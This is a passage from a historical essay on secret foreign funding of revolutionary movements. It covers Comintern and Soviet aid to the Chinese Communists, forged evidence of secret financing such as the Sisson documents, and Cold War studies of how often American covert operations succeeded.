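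The Comintern's paymaster in Shanghai, who used the names Albrecht and Max, complained that the money also led comrades from the provinces to tell the Russians what they wanted to hear. He said every report described preparations for a rising in detail when the Russians favoured risings, then dealt with organisation once they turned to that. He also accused the Chinese of asking several Soviet agencies to pay for the same thing. He may have exaggerated, since he was defending his own control of the cash, but his complaint is a reason to distrust the success stories in the Comintern's files.

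The Chinese had complaints of their own. In 1929 the Comintern cut the subsidy to about 33,000 yuan a month, and the paymaster handed it over in as many as ten instalments. The price of silver was falling, so the 15,000 dollars that had bought 33,000 yuan would buy 42,000 by early 1930. The party went on receiving 33,000, a loss of

9,000 ÷ 42,000 ≈ 21 per cent.

Moscow sent much of its aid to Shanghai as goods for a cover firm to sell, a method people had once suspected Fürstenberg's business in Stockholm of using. By August 1930 the firm had unsold stock worth 140,000 dollars and could not pay the Chinese Communist Party. Stalin and Pyatnitsky had personally promised Zhou Enlai that summer that the arrears would be settled, but in October the Chinese leaders wrote to Stalin that they were still owed 179,700 yuan for the months since February. They could not rent safe houses, replace a printing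 works that the police had raided, or send people to the rural bases, which cost 200 to 240 yuan each. Soviet officers in Shanghai blamed one comrade's death mainly on his having no money for lodgings.

Moscow replaced the paymaster, and by 1931 the Chinese Communist Party was getting 15,000 dollars a month without much trouble. Xiang Zhongfa, its general secretary, gave the same figure to the Nationalist police after they caught him that June. The figure also appears in the Comintern's own papers, so it does not rest only on a prisoner's word.

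By then the party was also starting to raise its own money by force. Since 1927 Mao and others had been setting up bases in the hills of southern China, where they confiscated landlords' property and collected taxes. In May 1931 a Soviet officer reported that the Chinese Red Army had sent several hundred thousand silver dollars to the leadership in Shanghai, perhaps as much as the Comintern was paying in a year. Branches outside the army's reach had a harder time. Dai and Li (2024) describe local committees in Jiangxi province telling members to find jobs, chasing dues and holding fewer meetings as grants from the centre shrank.

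Police raids made Shanghai too dangerous, and by early 1933 the central leadership had moved to the Jiangxi base. The regular stipend ended around this time, although there are few records for 1932 to 1934. In the second half of 1934 the party lost contact with Moscow. That October the Nationalist army forced it out of Jiangxi. For the next year, on the Long March to the north-west, the party lived on what it could seize or buy.

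The Communist Party was not immediately self-sufficient in its new base. After restoring radio contact with Moscow in June 1936, it asked for three million yuan a month. The Comintern refused to pay monthly but promised 550,000 dollars, and the first instalment reached Shanghai that December. Zhang Wentian, then the party's leading secretary, had been telegraphing for weeks to ask where the money was, because 80,000 to 90,000 people depended on it for food.

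## Soviet help for the Chinese Communists in Manchuria, 1945 to 1946

By August 1945 the Chinese Communists no longer needed Moscow's money to feed themselves. The party was 24 years old and claimed about 1.2 million members, roughly a million soldiers and authority over about 100 million people, mostly in the countryside of northern and central China. It had grown during the war with Japan, when Japanese forces drove Nationalist officials out of large areas but could not garrison them. Moscow sent occasional grants in those years, but they were too small to support an army of that size.

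### What the party had without Moscow

Each Communist base area lived mainly on grain collected from its own villages. The best records come from the region around Yan'an, the party's capital. The region had only about 1.5 million people, and *Poisonous Pandas*, a history of Chinese cigarette making, describes it as barren and drought-ridden. Until 1940 most of its government's cash came from outside, chiefly from the Nationalists, who were funding part of the Communist army as an ally against Japan. Chiang Kai-shek then stopped the payments and blockaded the region, and in 1941 the Communists roughly doubled the grain tax. When lightning killed a county official that summer, a farmer said it was a pity it had not struck Mao.

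The party also ran businesses, including cigarette factories, and some of its firms operated secretly in Nationalist territory. *How CPC Financial Front Organizations Played a Key Role* (Jin and Duan, 2021) describes Kuang Ta, a medical supplies company that five sympathisers founded in 1933. From 1940 the company moved money to party organisations, and it reportedly provided millions of US dollars by 1949. The account relies heavily on a founder's son and gives no company records, so the total is uncertain.

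Opium was a larger source of income. The Taiwanese historian Chen Yung-fa documented the trade in *The Blooming Poppy under the Red Sun* (1995), partly from the party's own financial papers, where the drug appears as a "special product". Estimates based on his work suggest that opium provided between a quarter and two-fifths of the Yan'an government's revenue from 1942 to 1945. Xie Juezai, a senior official, wrote in his diary in January 1945 that Mao had admitted to growing "a certain thing", because the party could not otherwise have got through its difficulties. Opium may therefore have kept the headquarters going, but it can't have paid for the whole movement, since fewer than one in fifty of the people under Communist rule lived in the Yan'an region.

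These resources could support a large force of light infantry, but not one that could take and hold cities. Mao told the party in the spring of 1945 that its bases had no heavy industry and were not connected to each other. Manchuria had industry and a Soviet border, and Mao wanted 150,000 to 200,000 men ready to go there and get aircraft and artillery. He was so sure of foreign help that he told his comrades to cut off his head if it did not come.

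### August to October 1945

About 1.5 million Soviet troops attacked the Japanese in Manchuria on 9 August 1945 and defeated them within two weeks. On 14 August the Soviet government signed a treaty with Chiang's government, promising to aid only that government and respect its authority in Manchuria. In return, the Soviets received a naval base at Port Arthur, privileges in the nearby port of Dalian, and a half share in the main railway.

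Yang Kuisong, the historian of the Comintern subsidies, used the party's telegrams in *戰後中共奪取東北始末* to reconstruct what followed. On 20 August the leaders in Yan'an ordered about 20,000 troops to Manchuria. At almost the same time, Mao received a telegram from Stalin telling him to make peace with Chiang. The leaders were furious, but they cut the plan back to sending only organisers, and Mao flew to the Nationalist capital to negotiate. By 29 August the leaders had decided that Soviet commanders would probably tolerate troops who came quietly. They told their men to use local names, take minor roads and keep out of the newspapers.

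On 14 September a Soviet lieutenant colonel flew to Yan'an with an official message that neither Chinese army could enter Manchuria until the Soviets had left. That evening he said privately that everything would be easy if the Communist troops stopped calling themselves the Eighth Route Army, the name of their main force. Five days later the party decided to concentrate on the north, and about 100,000 men set off for Manchuria and neighbouring provinces. Only about 2,000 had reached Manchuria by the end of September, but they had enlisted more than 40,000 others, mostly soldiers from Japan's puppet army.

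The Soviets became much more generous after American marines landed at Tianjin on 30 September. On 3 October a member of the Soviet military council in Shenyang, Manchuria's largest city, urged the Communists to station 250,000 men in the south to keep the Nationalists out. Soviet commanders offered them 30,000 rifles, 100 machine guns and 15 artillery pieces. The next day they offered all the Japanese arms stored in eight cities, but the Communists did not have enough men there to collect them. Later that month the Soviets refused to let Nationalist troops land at Dalian and allowed the Communists to occupy two other ports, Yingkou and Huludao.

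### The reversal and the withdrawal

Nationalist troops, whom American ships had brought north, attacked the pass at Shanhaiguan on 3 November. A week later the Soviets told the Communists that they would let Nationalist troops fly into the cities, and would disarm any Communists who resisted. Soviet representatives explained that Moscow's interests should be the highest interests of communists everywhere. Around 20 November the Soviets ordered the Communists out of every city on the main railway. The Communist leaders in Yan'an replied that they could only obey.

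The Soviets were still helping the Communists. That month they sent them arms from Port Arthur and Korea for the first time, and let the party keep offices in the cities. Chen Hui, who studied Soviet policy during the American attempt to mediate in the civil war, writes that Moscow moved gradually from working with the Nationalists to conditional support for the Communists, because it feared losing the privileges it had just regained. In November, Soviet support for the Communists had threatened those privileges by giving Chiang grounds to appeal to President Truman.

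Soviet troops were supposed to leave by early December, but Chiang's government twice asked them to stay because it was not ready to take over. The Soviets used the time to remove machinery. By Yang's account, they had taken more than a fifth of Manchuria's machines by the end of November. A photograph in the Truman Library, supplied by Chinese officials, shows Soviet soldiers taking heavy equipment out of a factory.

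When the Soviets withdrew, between March and 3 May 1946, they encouraged the Communists to fight for the cities and asked why the party had been so polite to the Americans. They also told the Communists in advance when Soviet troops would leave.

| City | Soviet troops left | Who took over | Who held it in June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenyang | March | Nationalists | Nationalists |
| Siping | March | Communists, after a brief Nationalist administration | Nationalists |
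| Jilin | March | Communists | Nationalists |
| Changchun | April | Communists, after fighting | Nationalists |
| Qiqihar | April | Communists | Communists |
| Harbin | April | Communists | Communists |
| Dalian | Stayed | Communist-run council under Soviet control | The same |

The Communists defended Siping for a month and lost nearly 20,000 men killed and wounded before giving it up in May. Changchun and Jilin fell within days. The Nationalists stopped at the Songhua River, leaving the Communists with most of the north.

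### Counting the weapons

Published figures for the Japanese arms range from a few tens of thousands of rifles to about 700,000. Much of the disagreement arises because the figures measure different things.

| Source | What it counts | Rifles | Machine guns | Guns and mortars | Tanks | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet official history | Captured by two of the three Soviet army groups | Not given | Not given | 3,704 | 600 | 861 |
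| Yang | Offered on 3 October 1945 | 30,000 | 100 | 15 | None | None |
| Communist claim of 1949 | Received | 300,000 | 4,800 | 1,200 | 360 | Not given |

The first row comes from *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, which two Soviet writers wrote after Moscow and Peking had fallen out. They complained that Mao had slandered Soviet policy, and said the Soviet army had equipped the Communists with first-class Japanese weapons, but they gave totals only for what the Soviets had captured. Other Soviet accounts give almost identical numbers for weapons handed over, and add about 12,000 machine guns and nearly 680 depots. They therefore treat everything captured as if the Communists had received it. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the ammunition.

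Chinese historians rely more on telegrams and memoirs, which record specific offers and deliveries. Zeng Kelin, whose troops were the first Communists to reach Shenyang, recalled taking some 20,000 rifles, 1,000 machine guns and 156 guns and mortars from one depot before the Soviets closed it. Acting on his early reports of abundant weapons, the party ordered officers for a hundred regiments on 15 September to travel to Manchuria unarmed. Some of the troops who followed also left their weapons behind, then found that the Soviets would not open the stores.

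The 1949 claim is the most useful total, but it comes from the website Weapons and Warfare, which does not say where the Communists made the claim. The claim also dates the transfer to August 1945, when hardly any Communist troops were in Manchuria to receive the arms. The website cites other reports that the Soviets rationed the arms and delivered them in instalments until mid-1947. These reports fit Yang's account better.

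If 300,000 rifles is about right, we can estimate their share of the Communists' arms. The party claimed to have captured nearly 900,000 rifles from the Nationalists in the two years to June 1948. The Soviet share of the rifles it gained from these two sources was therefore

300,000 ÷ (300,000 + 900,000) = 25 per cent.

The Soviet share of all Communist rifles in 1948 must have been lower, because this estimate leaves out rifles the party made or already had in 1945. If the Soviets supplied 700,000 rifles instead of 300,000, their share of the rifles gained would rise to 44 per cent. The same method gives a Soviet share of about 7 per cent for machine guns. Artillery is harder to estimate. The party counted about 1,100 heavy field and mountain guns among its captures, so the 1,200 Soviet pieces made up about half of the total if they were of the same kind. If many were mortars, the share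 was much smaller.

The proportion was probably higher in Manchuria. In *Manchurian Situation Critical for China*, a newspaper report from June 1947, a Nationalist intelligence officer said the Soviets had equipped 600,000 of the 800,000 Communists fighting there. He was explaining why his side was losing, so his figure is best treated as an upper limit. The Nationalists' later complaint to the United Nations, part of which survives in *Appendix B*, also accused the Soviets of supplying Soviet-made arms. Its examples include 13 cases of explosives and some captured rifles and machine guns, which suggests at least a few Soviet-made weapons reached the Communists.

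The aircraft made little difference to the fighting. Most were damaged, and the Communists had almost nobody who could fly them. They opened an aviation school in March 1946, with captured Japanese airmen as instructors, but had no combat squadron until the summer of 1949.

### Railways, shells and a safe border

Territory probably helped the Communists more than the rifles did. In northern Manchuria they held big cities for the first time, with the Soviet Union and North Korea to their rear. There they could train gunners, treat the wounded and repair equipment, which had been difficult in bases that the Japanese raided every year. In September 1945 a Soviet general told them they could retreat into Outer Mongolia if necessary.

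After the Nationalists cut Manchuria in two in 1946, the Communists in the south sent thousands of wounded soldiers and dependants into North Korea, and moved troops and supplies through it. Soviet ships also carried food to Dalian, some of it by way of North Korean ports. Much of the other Soviet help was trade. From December 1946 the Communists bought fuel, cloth, medicine and vehicles from the Soviet Union, largely in exchange for grain and soya beans. In that sense they financed much of their own war effort, though only the Soviet Union could sell to them.

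Dalian's factories were useful because the Nationalists could not attack them without attacking the Soviet army. The Communists set up a munitions company there in 1947. By Chinese accounts, it made about half a million artillery shells, many of which went by sea to Communist armies in eastern China. According to *Soviet-Chinese Relations, 1945–1970*, the city's shipyard had more than 2,000 workers by the end of 1947.

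According to the same book, Soviet engineers rebuilt a 987-metre bridge over the Songhua in the summer of 1948. Japanese engineers had estimated that the work would take 18 months, but the Soviets finished it in two months, in time for that autumn's offensive. Some of the book's other railway figures are doubtful. It says the engineers had restored over 15,000 kilometres of track by December, but that Manchuria's entire network was 10,000 kilometres long in 1945. Either the first figure counts some lines more than once or one of the two is wrong.

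### Whether the help decided the war

*Who lost the battle for Manchuria?* (Batson, 2017) quotes the sociologist Andrew Walder's view that the Communists won by conventional warfare between large modern armies. Polit, in *Chińska wojna domowa 1946–1949 w zachodniej historiografii*, argues that since the 1980s it has become increasingly clear that Mao had a professional army equipped by the Soviet Union. The old picture of peasant guerrillas wearing down a modern army is wrong for these years, but the estimates above suggest that the Communists took most of their weapons from the Nationalists rather than receiving them from a foreign sponsor.

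In his 1987 study of the Communists in Manchuria, Steven Levine put more weight on what they did in the villages. They gave peasants land and demanded soldiers, grain and labour in return. By official count, about 1.6 million people in Manchuria joined the Communist forces during the civil war. Not all of them joined willingly. A 2018 study in Area Studies Tsukuba covers resistance to the recruitment drives as well as obedience.

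The Cold War historian Odd Arne Westad treats Soviet help as important to the Communists' foothold in Manchuria, but explains their final victory mainly by Chiang's military and political mistakes. Chiang sent many of his best divisions to the far end of a long railway before he controlled the territory along it. His commanders also turned away many soldiers of the former puppet army, whom the Communists readily enlisted.

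Niu Jun argues that the Americans and Soviets restrained each other enough to leave the two Chinese parties competing on their own strength. Ji Yongzhen (2020), in a study of Communist propaganda in Manchuria, argues that Soviet aid was not decisive but cannot be ignored. Yang thinks the Communists had achieved their main aim by the summer of 1946, even though they had lost the big cities. They had a secure base next to the Soviet Union and time to learn how to use their new weapons. He writes that victory was then only a matter of time.

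Matsumura has criticised histories of the Sino-Soviet alliance for assuming that the Communists were bound to win from 1945. In June 1946, few people would have expected them to win. According to *东北战场之战略易势(1946. 10-1947. 7)*, the Communists gained the advantage in Manchuria between October 1946 and July 1947, winning a series of battles and forcing the Nationalists back into a few strongholds. Soviet combat troops had left by then, except around Dalian and Port Arthur, so Chinese commanders and soldiers deserve the credit for the fighting.

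Land reform in the villages strengthened the Communists, but it depended on Soviet help. They could carry it out in northern Manchuria because they controlled the region, and they controlled it because the Soviets had kept the Nationalists out for months and then told the party when Soviet troops would leave. If Soviet commanders had opened Dalian to Chiang's troops in October 1945, the Nationalists could have occupied the railway cities before most of the Communists arrived. The Communists would still have had a million soldiers and large parts of northern China, so they might have won anyway, but probably later and with far less artillery. They might also have ended up with only part of the country.

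The Communists finished conquering Manchuria in November 1948, about eleven months before Mao proclaimed the People's Republic (Matsumoto 1999). By then they had around a million men there, up from about 400,000 when the Soviets left.

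## Forged documents and false stories of secret financing

Government archives hold real records of Moscow's help for the Chinese Communists and Berlin's payments for revolution in Russia. Forgers and ghostwriters have also produced false records, and governments and historians accepted some of them for decades. The most successful were the Sisson documents, which the American government published in 1918 as proof that Lenin and Trotsky were German agents.

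### Letters for every embassy

Early in 1918 the Paris daily *Le Petit Parisien* printed a set of letters and bank orders about German money for the Bolsheviks. *German Gold for Lenin*, on Papers Past, is the English version that a New Zealand newspaper printed that April. In one letter, a man called Svenson reported paying 315,000 marks into Lenin's account at Kronstadt, the naval base near Petrograd. The most important document was order No. 7433 of the German Imperial Bank, dated 2 March 1917. It told bank representatives in Switzerland to expect requests for propaganda money, sent from Russia through Finland, from Lenin, Zinoviev, Kamenev, Trotsky, Kozłowski, Sumenson and others.

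On that date Lenin and Zinoviev were in Switzerland, Kamenev was in Siberia, and Trotsky was in New York and not yet a Bolshevik. Nobody in Berlin could have known that they would soon be working together. But by autumn 1917 a forger could have taken most of the names from newspaper reports of the July accusation.

On 9 February the American ambassador in Petrograd, David Francis, cabled a similar set to Washington. *The Ambassador in Russia (Francis) to the Secretary of State* contains several letters that are plainly the same as those in the Paris paper, but the details differ.

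| Letter | Francis's cable | *Le Petit Parisien* |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp Scheidemann, 25 August 1917 | 150,000 kroner | 150,000 marks |
| Svenson, on passports and 207,000 marks | 8 September | 12 September |
| Parvus, 14 July 1917 | 180,000 marks for "Mr. Mir" to travel to Finland | 180,000 marks sent to "M. Mor", for Lenin's journey to Finland |

Translators or telegraph clerks may have caused some of these differences. "Mor" could also be a garbled reference to Carl Moor, the Swiss socialist who did bring German money to Stockholm that summer, though the resemblance may be a coincidence.

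Francis told Washington that the papers had reached him "from widely different sources", but, as EBSCO's *George F. Kennan Proves Russian Sisson Documents Are Fakes* explains, a Petrograd journalist named Evgeni Semenov had arranged for sets to turn up at the Allied embassies. Nearly all the papers supposedly came from the files of Kerensky's secret service, so Francis asked why Kerensky had not used them against the Bolsheviks in July. He answered that German agents inside the government might have prevented it, and so treated a reason for doubt as further evidence of the plot. He also advised against publishing the papers immediately.

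### The American pamphlet

Edgar Sisson, a former editor of *Cosmopolitan*, helped Francis write the cable. He was in Petrograd for the Committee on Public Information, the American wartime propaganda agency, and he wanted originals. Within about four weeks he had bought many more papers from Semenov, including 14 supposed originals.

The second batch of forgeries supported the first suspiciously well. In its first document, two Bolshevik officials reported removing the Imperial Bank's order from the Ministry of Justice. In its second, a German officer complained that he had just caught an agent carrying the order.

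American newspapers began printing the documents on 15 September 1918. In October the government published about 70 of them in the Committee on Public Information's *The German-Bolshevik Conspiracy* (1918). According to the pamphlet's introduction, the German General Staff had arranged the Bolshevik revolution and German banks had paid for it. In one letter, German intelligence told the Bolsheviks whom to elect to their executive committee. In another, a bank representative announced 50 million gold roubles for the Red Guards and for agitators. A third document concerned an order to send three German submarines to the Pacific on the Trans-Siberian Railway.

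Sisson had an explanation for most oddities. He thought one letter headed "Berlin" had probably been written in Finland, and noted that someone had crossed out the word with a pen on some other letterheads. He wrote that stationery was hard to get in Petrograd. He admitted that he had neither originals nor authenticated copies of most of the papers in the first set. He printed them in an appendix because "they fit to other fabrics of proof", but did not rely on them as proof.

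The *New York Evening Post* challenged the documents within a week. On 18 October the Committee's chairman asked a board of historians to examine them. Eight days later the board's two experts reported that they saw no reason to doubt 53 of the 68 they had judged. One of them, J. Franklin Jameson, was a distinguished historian who knew no Russian, so the verdict depended on the other, Samuel Harper, who taught Russian at the University of Chicago. Harper wrote in his memoirs that he had let himself be used for patriotic and political reasons.

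### Kennan's tests

The originals of the Sisson documents disappeared when President Wilson left office in 1921 and turned up in a safe in 1952. George F. Kennan, an American diplomat and historian, then made the first thorough study of them, *The Sisson Documents* (Kennan, 1956). He began by pointing out that if they were genuine, the German General Staff would have had to run two fully staffed offices in Petrograd, an enemy capital, for months without anyone else noticing. Germany did have two official missions there that winter, but the Bolsheviks restricted their movements, and Berlin withdrew them for their own safety before its army attacked in February 1918. According to the documents, however, the General Staff's offices stayed open, and on 26 February, in the middle of the German advance, one of them was still ordering the Bolsheviks to withdraw the Red Guard from Finland.

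Kennan also searched German records for signs of secret control over the Bolsheviks. He found none in the captured Foreign Ministry files on the Brest-Litovsk talks or in the German parliament's post-war inquiry into the country's defeat. A lack of archival evidence is often inconclusive, but here it counts strongly against such control, because no minister or general mentioned having any hold over the Bolsheviks even when Trotsky was refusing to sign a treaty and the Germans badly needed a way to put pressure on him.

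Eighteen of the documents carry the signature of one officer, "Colonel R. Bauer". When Allied officials could not find him in the German army lists, Semenov said the name was a cover for a man called Bayermeister. There was a real Lieutenant Bauermeister, a Russian-speaking intelligence officer whose name the Russian press had printed in 1915. In the summer of 1917, when the documents placed him at a meeting with Lenin in Kronstadt, he was serving with an Austrian army in the Carpathians. He ridiculed the story in his memoirs, written in 1933 and 1934, and seemed to know of only one of the documents.

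The physical evidence pointed the same way:

- The German letterheads contained mistakes, yet the officers wrote perfect Russian.
- Russia changed its calendar in February 1918, and the dates on the papers did not follow the Soviet government's practice of giving both the old and the new style.
- The same typewriter had produced letters that supposedly came from different offices.
- The handwriting of people who should have had nothing to do with each other matched.

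The Russian historian Gennady Sobolev later found another dating error. One German letter dated 25 October 1917 is addressed to the Council of People's Commissars, which the Bolsheviks did not set up or name until the next day by the Russian calendar.

The sums were also too large. The letter announcing 50 million gold roubles, about 108 million marks at the pre-war exchange rate, is dated 8 January 1918. From 1914 to the end of January 1918, the Foreign Ministry allocated only about 40.6 million marks to all its Russian schemes.

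The physical evidence is a better way to settle the question than the story's implausibility, because true stories can also be implausible. In 1916, few people would have believed that the Kaiser's government would soon transport Lenin across Germany.

### The likely author

Semenov told the head of Scotland Yard that he had got the papers from another journalist, Anton Ossendowski. Ossendowski had spent part of the war writing attacks on German firms in the Russian Far East, particularly Kunst and Albers of Vladivostok and its head, Adolph Dattan. The Russian authorities exiled Dattan to Tomsk, and one of the Sisson documents lists him there as a German agent. A forger had no need to include a Vladivostok merchant, so Dattan's appearance suggests that the forger was Ossendowski, who had a grudge against him.

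V. A. Panov, a retired Russian naval officer, was also among the people named. He was so angry that he studied the handwriting himself, and he concluded that Ossendowski had written all the signatures and marginal notes in the main set. According to EBSCO, Kennan agreed and called the evidence against Ossendowski "powerful and persuasive". Ossendowski later became famous for his travel book *Beasts, Men and Gods*.

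Historians differ on how much harm the pamphlet did. According to History News Network's *Lessons from White House disinformation a century ago*, the documents fed the Red Scare and helped to justify American military intervention in Russia. Kennan thought they got little attention because of the excitement over the end of the war. Their publication cannot have caused the intervention, because American troops had landed at Vladivostok and Archangel before newspapers printed any of them, though Wilson had received Sisson's report in May.

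The documents continued to circulate after Kennan's article. The catalogue of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum lists a Californian reprint of the pamphlet from about 1970. *Правда о Ленине* (Kozlov and Korneev, 2018), a partisan defence of Lenin, describes a campaign to popularise the documents in present-day Russia.

### Hitler's imaginary banker

In 1933 an Amsterdam publisher brought out a short book in Dutch about the sources of Nazi money. The author was supposedly "Sidney Warburg", an American banker who had met Hitler three times and arranged payments of 10 million dollars in 1929, 15 million in 1931 and 7 million in 1933. The Warburgs were a real German-Jewish banking family with members in Hamburg and New York, but none of them was called Sidney. The publisher withdrew the book. J. G. Schoup, who claimed to have translated it from English, probably wrote it himself.

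The sums alone should have made readers suspicious. The first payment would have been worth about

10 million × 4.2 = 42 million marks,

or 20,000 wage-years. Yet at the end of 1929 Nazi headquarters was making the Schwabing branch, which had an income of 1,100 marks, pay the dues of members who had not paid. The second payment, about 63 million marks, would have covered even the highest common estimate of the party's debts in late 1932 five times over.

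### Thyssen's memoir

*I Paid Hitler* is harder to judge because its supposed author, Fritz Thyssen, was a real person who did pay Hitler. Thyssen broke with the regime and left Germany when war began in 1939. He dictated his recollections to Emery Reves, a literary agent, in France the following spring. The French authorities then handed him over to the Germans, who imprisoned him. Reves published the book in 1941 without Thyssen's final approval. Henry Turner examined the surviving drafts and found that Thyssen had checked only part of the text. Thyssen disowned some of it after the war.

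*I Paid Hitler* puts Fritz Thyssen's gifts to the Nazi party at a million marks. Other evidence supports the loan of about 300,000 marks for the Munich headquarters and a payment of 100,000 marks in 1932. Even if we count the whole loan as a gift, the book is the main evidence for the remaining 600,000 marks, including the 100,000 reportedly given in October 1923. The safest use of the book is as a guide to what to look for in other records. Its title has probably misled more people than its contents, since a million marks spread over a decade would have covered only about 3 per cent of Schönbach's estimate of the party's spending in 1932.

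### Jacob Schiff and the bankers

Soon after 1917, antisemites began to claim that Jewish bankers had paid for the Russian Revolution. They usually named Jacob Schiff, head of the New York bank Kuhn, Loeb. "Bolshevism and Judaism", a report dated 13 November 1918 and held in the State Department's files, made this charge. Its presence there proves only that somebody sent it to the government. In March 1919 Wickham Steed, editor of *The Times* of London, told President Wilson's adviser Edward House that Schiff, Warburg and other financiers were behind the moves to recognise the Bolshevik government.

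Schiff had in fact worked against the tsar. The pogroms outraged him, and during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905 he helped Japan raise about 200 million dollars in loans. He also paid for revolutionary literature for Russian prisoners of war in Japan. He publicly celebrated the tsar's fall, but he supported the Provisional Government, which the Bolsheviks overthrew.

The figure that writers usually quote for Jacob Schiff's supposed funding of the Bolsheviks, 20 million dollars, comes from a New York gossip column of February 1949. The columnist attributed the estimate to Schiff's grandson John, who was 12 or 13 in 1917. At the pre-war exchange rate, the sum was worth about 39 million roubles, more than 500 times the 75,000 roubles that *Pravda* asked its readers to give for a printing press in April 1917.

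Antony Sutton, a British-born economist, made these stories more respectable. In *Wall Street and the Bolshevik Revolution* (1974), he rejected the idea of a Jewish plot and blamed American finance as a whole. The book's appendix, *Selected Documents from Government Files of the United States and Great Britain*, includes material on Schiff's attitude to both Russian governments, and a blogger was still reposting it in 2015. Sutton used real archives, and some of his facts are true, such as the million dollars that the financier William Boyce Thompson spent in Russia in 1917. But he often suggested that two men shared a plan because they sat on the same board or had offices in the same building. In *Wall Street and the Rise of Hitler* (1976), he also argued that the "Sidney Warburg" story might be substantially true, although he knew that the family had denied it.

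### Why people go on believing them

People believe these stories partly because the secrecy was real. The records of the Provisional Government's case against Lenin stayed closed for 74 years, so nobody outside the Soviet state could check them. Forgers also built on facts. The Paris papers accused the Warburg family of paying Trotsky, and Fritz Warburg really had met a prominent Russian politician in Stockholm in 1916. Fifteen years after the papers appeared, believers could read claims that the family had paid both Trotsky and Hitler.

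Forgers also had willing buyers, because a paper that confirms what an official already suspects is easier to sell. Time magazine reported on "Protocol M", a supposed Communist plan for sabotage in Germany that surfaced in 1948. It said the plan matched probable Communist aims even if it was forged, and quoted the journalist Cyrus Sulzberger on a network of forgers who were selling secret papers to embassies, ministries and newspapers. In *The Sisson Documents and their ‘distinguished place’ in the history of disinformation*, Hamilton and Georgacopoulos (2021) argue that Sisson's purchases strengthened a story that Wilson's government was already telling.

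A movement's enemies have the most to gain from stories of secret financing. Kerensky's supporters could say that Germany had paid for the Bolshevik revolution instead of explaining why so many soldiers and workers had deserted them. German conservatives could blame foreign bankers for Hitler and ignore the third of German voters who had chosen him.

### When a forgery hides a real payment

Exposing a forgery can also lead people to reject true claims. In 1917 the Bolsheviks publicly attacked Ermolenko's hearsay, the weakest part of the case against them, but privately worried more about the telegrams. Lyandres notes that Soviet historians later did the same, and that many said counterintelligence and Aleksinsky had fabricated the evidence. The telegrams were genuine, although they did not prove what the government claimed.

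Kennan avoided this mistake. He thought the Bolsheviks might have received secret German subsidies in the summer and early autumn of 1917, and denied only that the Sisson documents were evidence of this. His article came out in June 1956, two months after Katkov published the best evidence for the German money, Kühlmann's telegram about the "steady flow of funds". Somebody who read only Kennan's conclusion might still have decided that the money was a myth.

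### Checks for a new claim

A reader who meets a new story of secret funding can test much of it without access to an archive.

- Find the earliest version, and ask how its author could have known. A figure that first appears decades later needs an older document behind it.
- Work out whether the sources that seem to agree got their information from the same person.
- Check the details that an outsider could verify, such as where people were on a given day. The historian Bertram Wolfe, in a letter to a journal, argued that a Spanish Communist's memoir was forged because it described a Soviet officer as two metres tall. Wolfe had met the man, who was more than a foot shorter.
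- Compare the sum with what the recipient is known to have spent and with what the sponsor had available.
- Look for the payment in the supposed sponsor's own files, if they are open.
- If the document seems genuine, ask whether it proves allocation, transmission, receipt or effect.
- If it is forged, discard it along with every claim that depends on it, and judge the remaining evidence as if the forgery had never existed.

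## What studies of many covert operations find

Estimating how often recipients of covert support win requires a list that includes the losers, and Lenin, Mussolini, Hitler and Mao all won. Germany's First World War record is one such list, but a dozen attempts by one government in one war are too few to generalise from. Political scientists have since compiled longer lists from the Cold War, because unusually many American and Soviet secrets from those years have become public.

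### Sixty-four American attempts

O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, listed every American attempt she could find to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. Working from declassified documents, congressional inquiries and press reports, she found 64 covert attempts and only six overt ones. She counted an attempt as a success if the people the United States backed came to power during it. By that test 25 of the covert attempts succeeded, or

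25 ÷ 64 ≈ 39 per cent.

The rate varied greatly with the method. Some operations used more than one, so the attempts in this table total more than 64.

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing an election | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Sponsoring a coup | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Promoting a democratic revolution | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Supporting dissidents, mostly armed | 35 | 4 | 11% |
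| Assassination | 3 | 0 | 0% |

A high success rate does not show that American help made the difference, because coups often succeed without it. O'Rourke cites a study by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who found that 48 per cent of all coups between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. If each of the 13 American-backed coups had had the same 48 per cent chance, nine or more would still have succeeded about one time in ten. American help may well have improved the odds, but 13 cases are too few to be sure.

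The same doubt applies to elections. O'Rourke notes that the parties Washington supported in France, Italy and Japan already had steady leads in the polls. In Poland, the Solidarity movement claimed more than nine million members before American covert aid began.

She thinks the money mattered most where there was a lot of it, as in Chile in 1964. By her account, the United States gave Eduardo Frei's presidential campaign at least $20 million, which was about $8 per voter and more than half of the campaign's cost. A US Senate committee reported in 1975 that the CIA spent about $2.6 million on Frei's election, and that American money covered more than half of his campaign. The two sums are too far apart to describe the same payments. Frei won by about 17 percentage points, so even a large subsidy may not have decided the result.

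The overall rate of 39 per cent also depends on what counts as one attempt. Thirteen of the 64 entries are operations that began in 1949 inside the Soviet Union or its European satellites. All were part of one policy, and all failed against the same kind of police state. Counting them as a single failure raises the overall rate to 25 out of 52, or 48 per cent, and the rate for supporting dissidents from 11 to 17 per cent. On the other hand, American support for Italy's centre parties from 1947 to 1968 counts as one success, although it covered five general elections.

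The United States succeeded in about 70 per cent of its covert attempts against governments allied to it, and in about 10 per cent of those against Soviet allies. In *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of O'Rourke's book, Ryan Grauer asked why rational officials would persist with a method that usually failed. Joshua Rovner suggested that leaders may try operations that are unlikely to succeed if they think they can deny responsibility.

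O'Rourke found that failed operations were followed by more conflict, which weakens the answer Zimmermann might have given, that a sponsor can afford many cheap failures. A country whose government survived an American attempt to remove it had a 50 per cent chance of a militarised dispute with the United States in the next ten years, compared with the usual 5 per cent or so. A militarised dispute involves at least a threat or display of force. The United States tended to target governments it was already quarrelling with, which would explain some of the gap, but the difference remained when O'Rourke compared the targets with similar countries that the United States had left alone.

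### Arming rebels

Only four of the 35 attempts to support dissidents put them in power. In Guatemala and Nicaragua, the United States also promoted a coup or influenced an election. The other two were Chad, where the operation did not stay secret, and Afghanistan, where the United States spent more than $6.6 billion in the 1980s. Afghanistan is a doubtful success by O'Rourke's own definition, because she dates the operation from 1979 to 1989 and the government in Kabul did not fall until 1992. Every attempt to help a region break away from its state failed.

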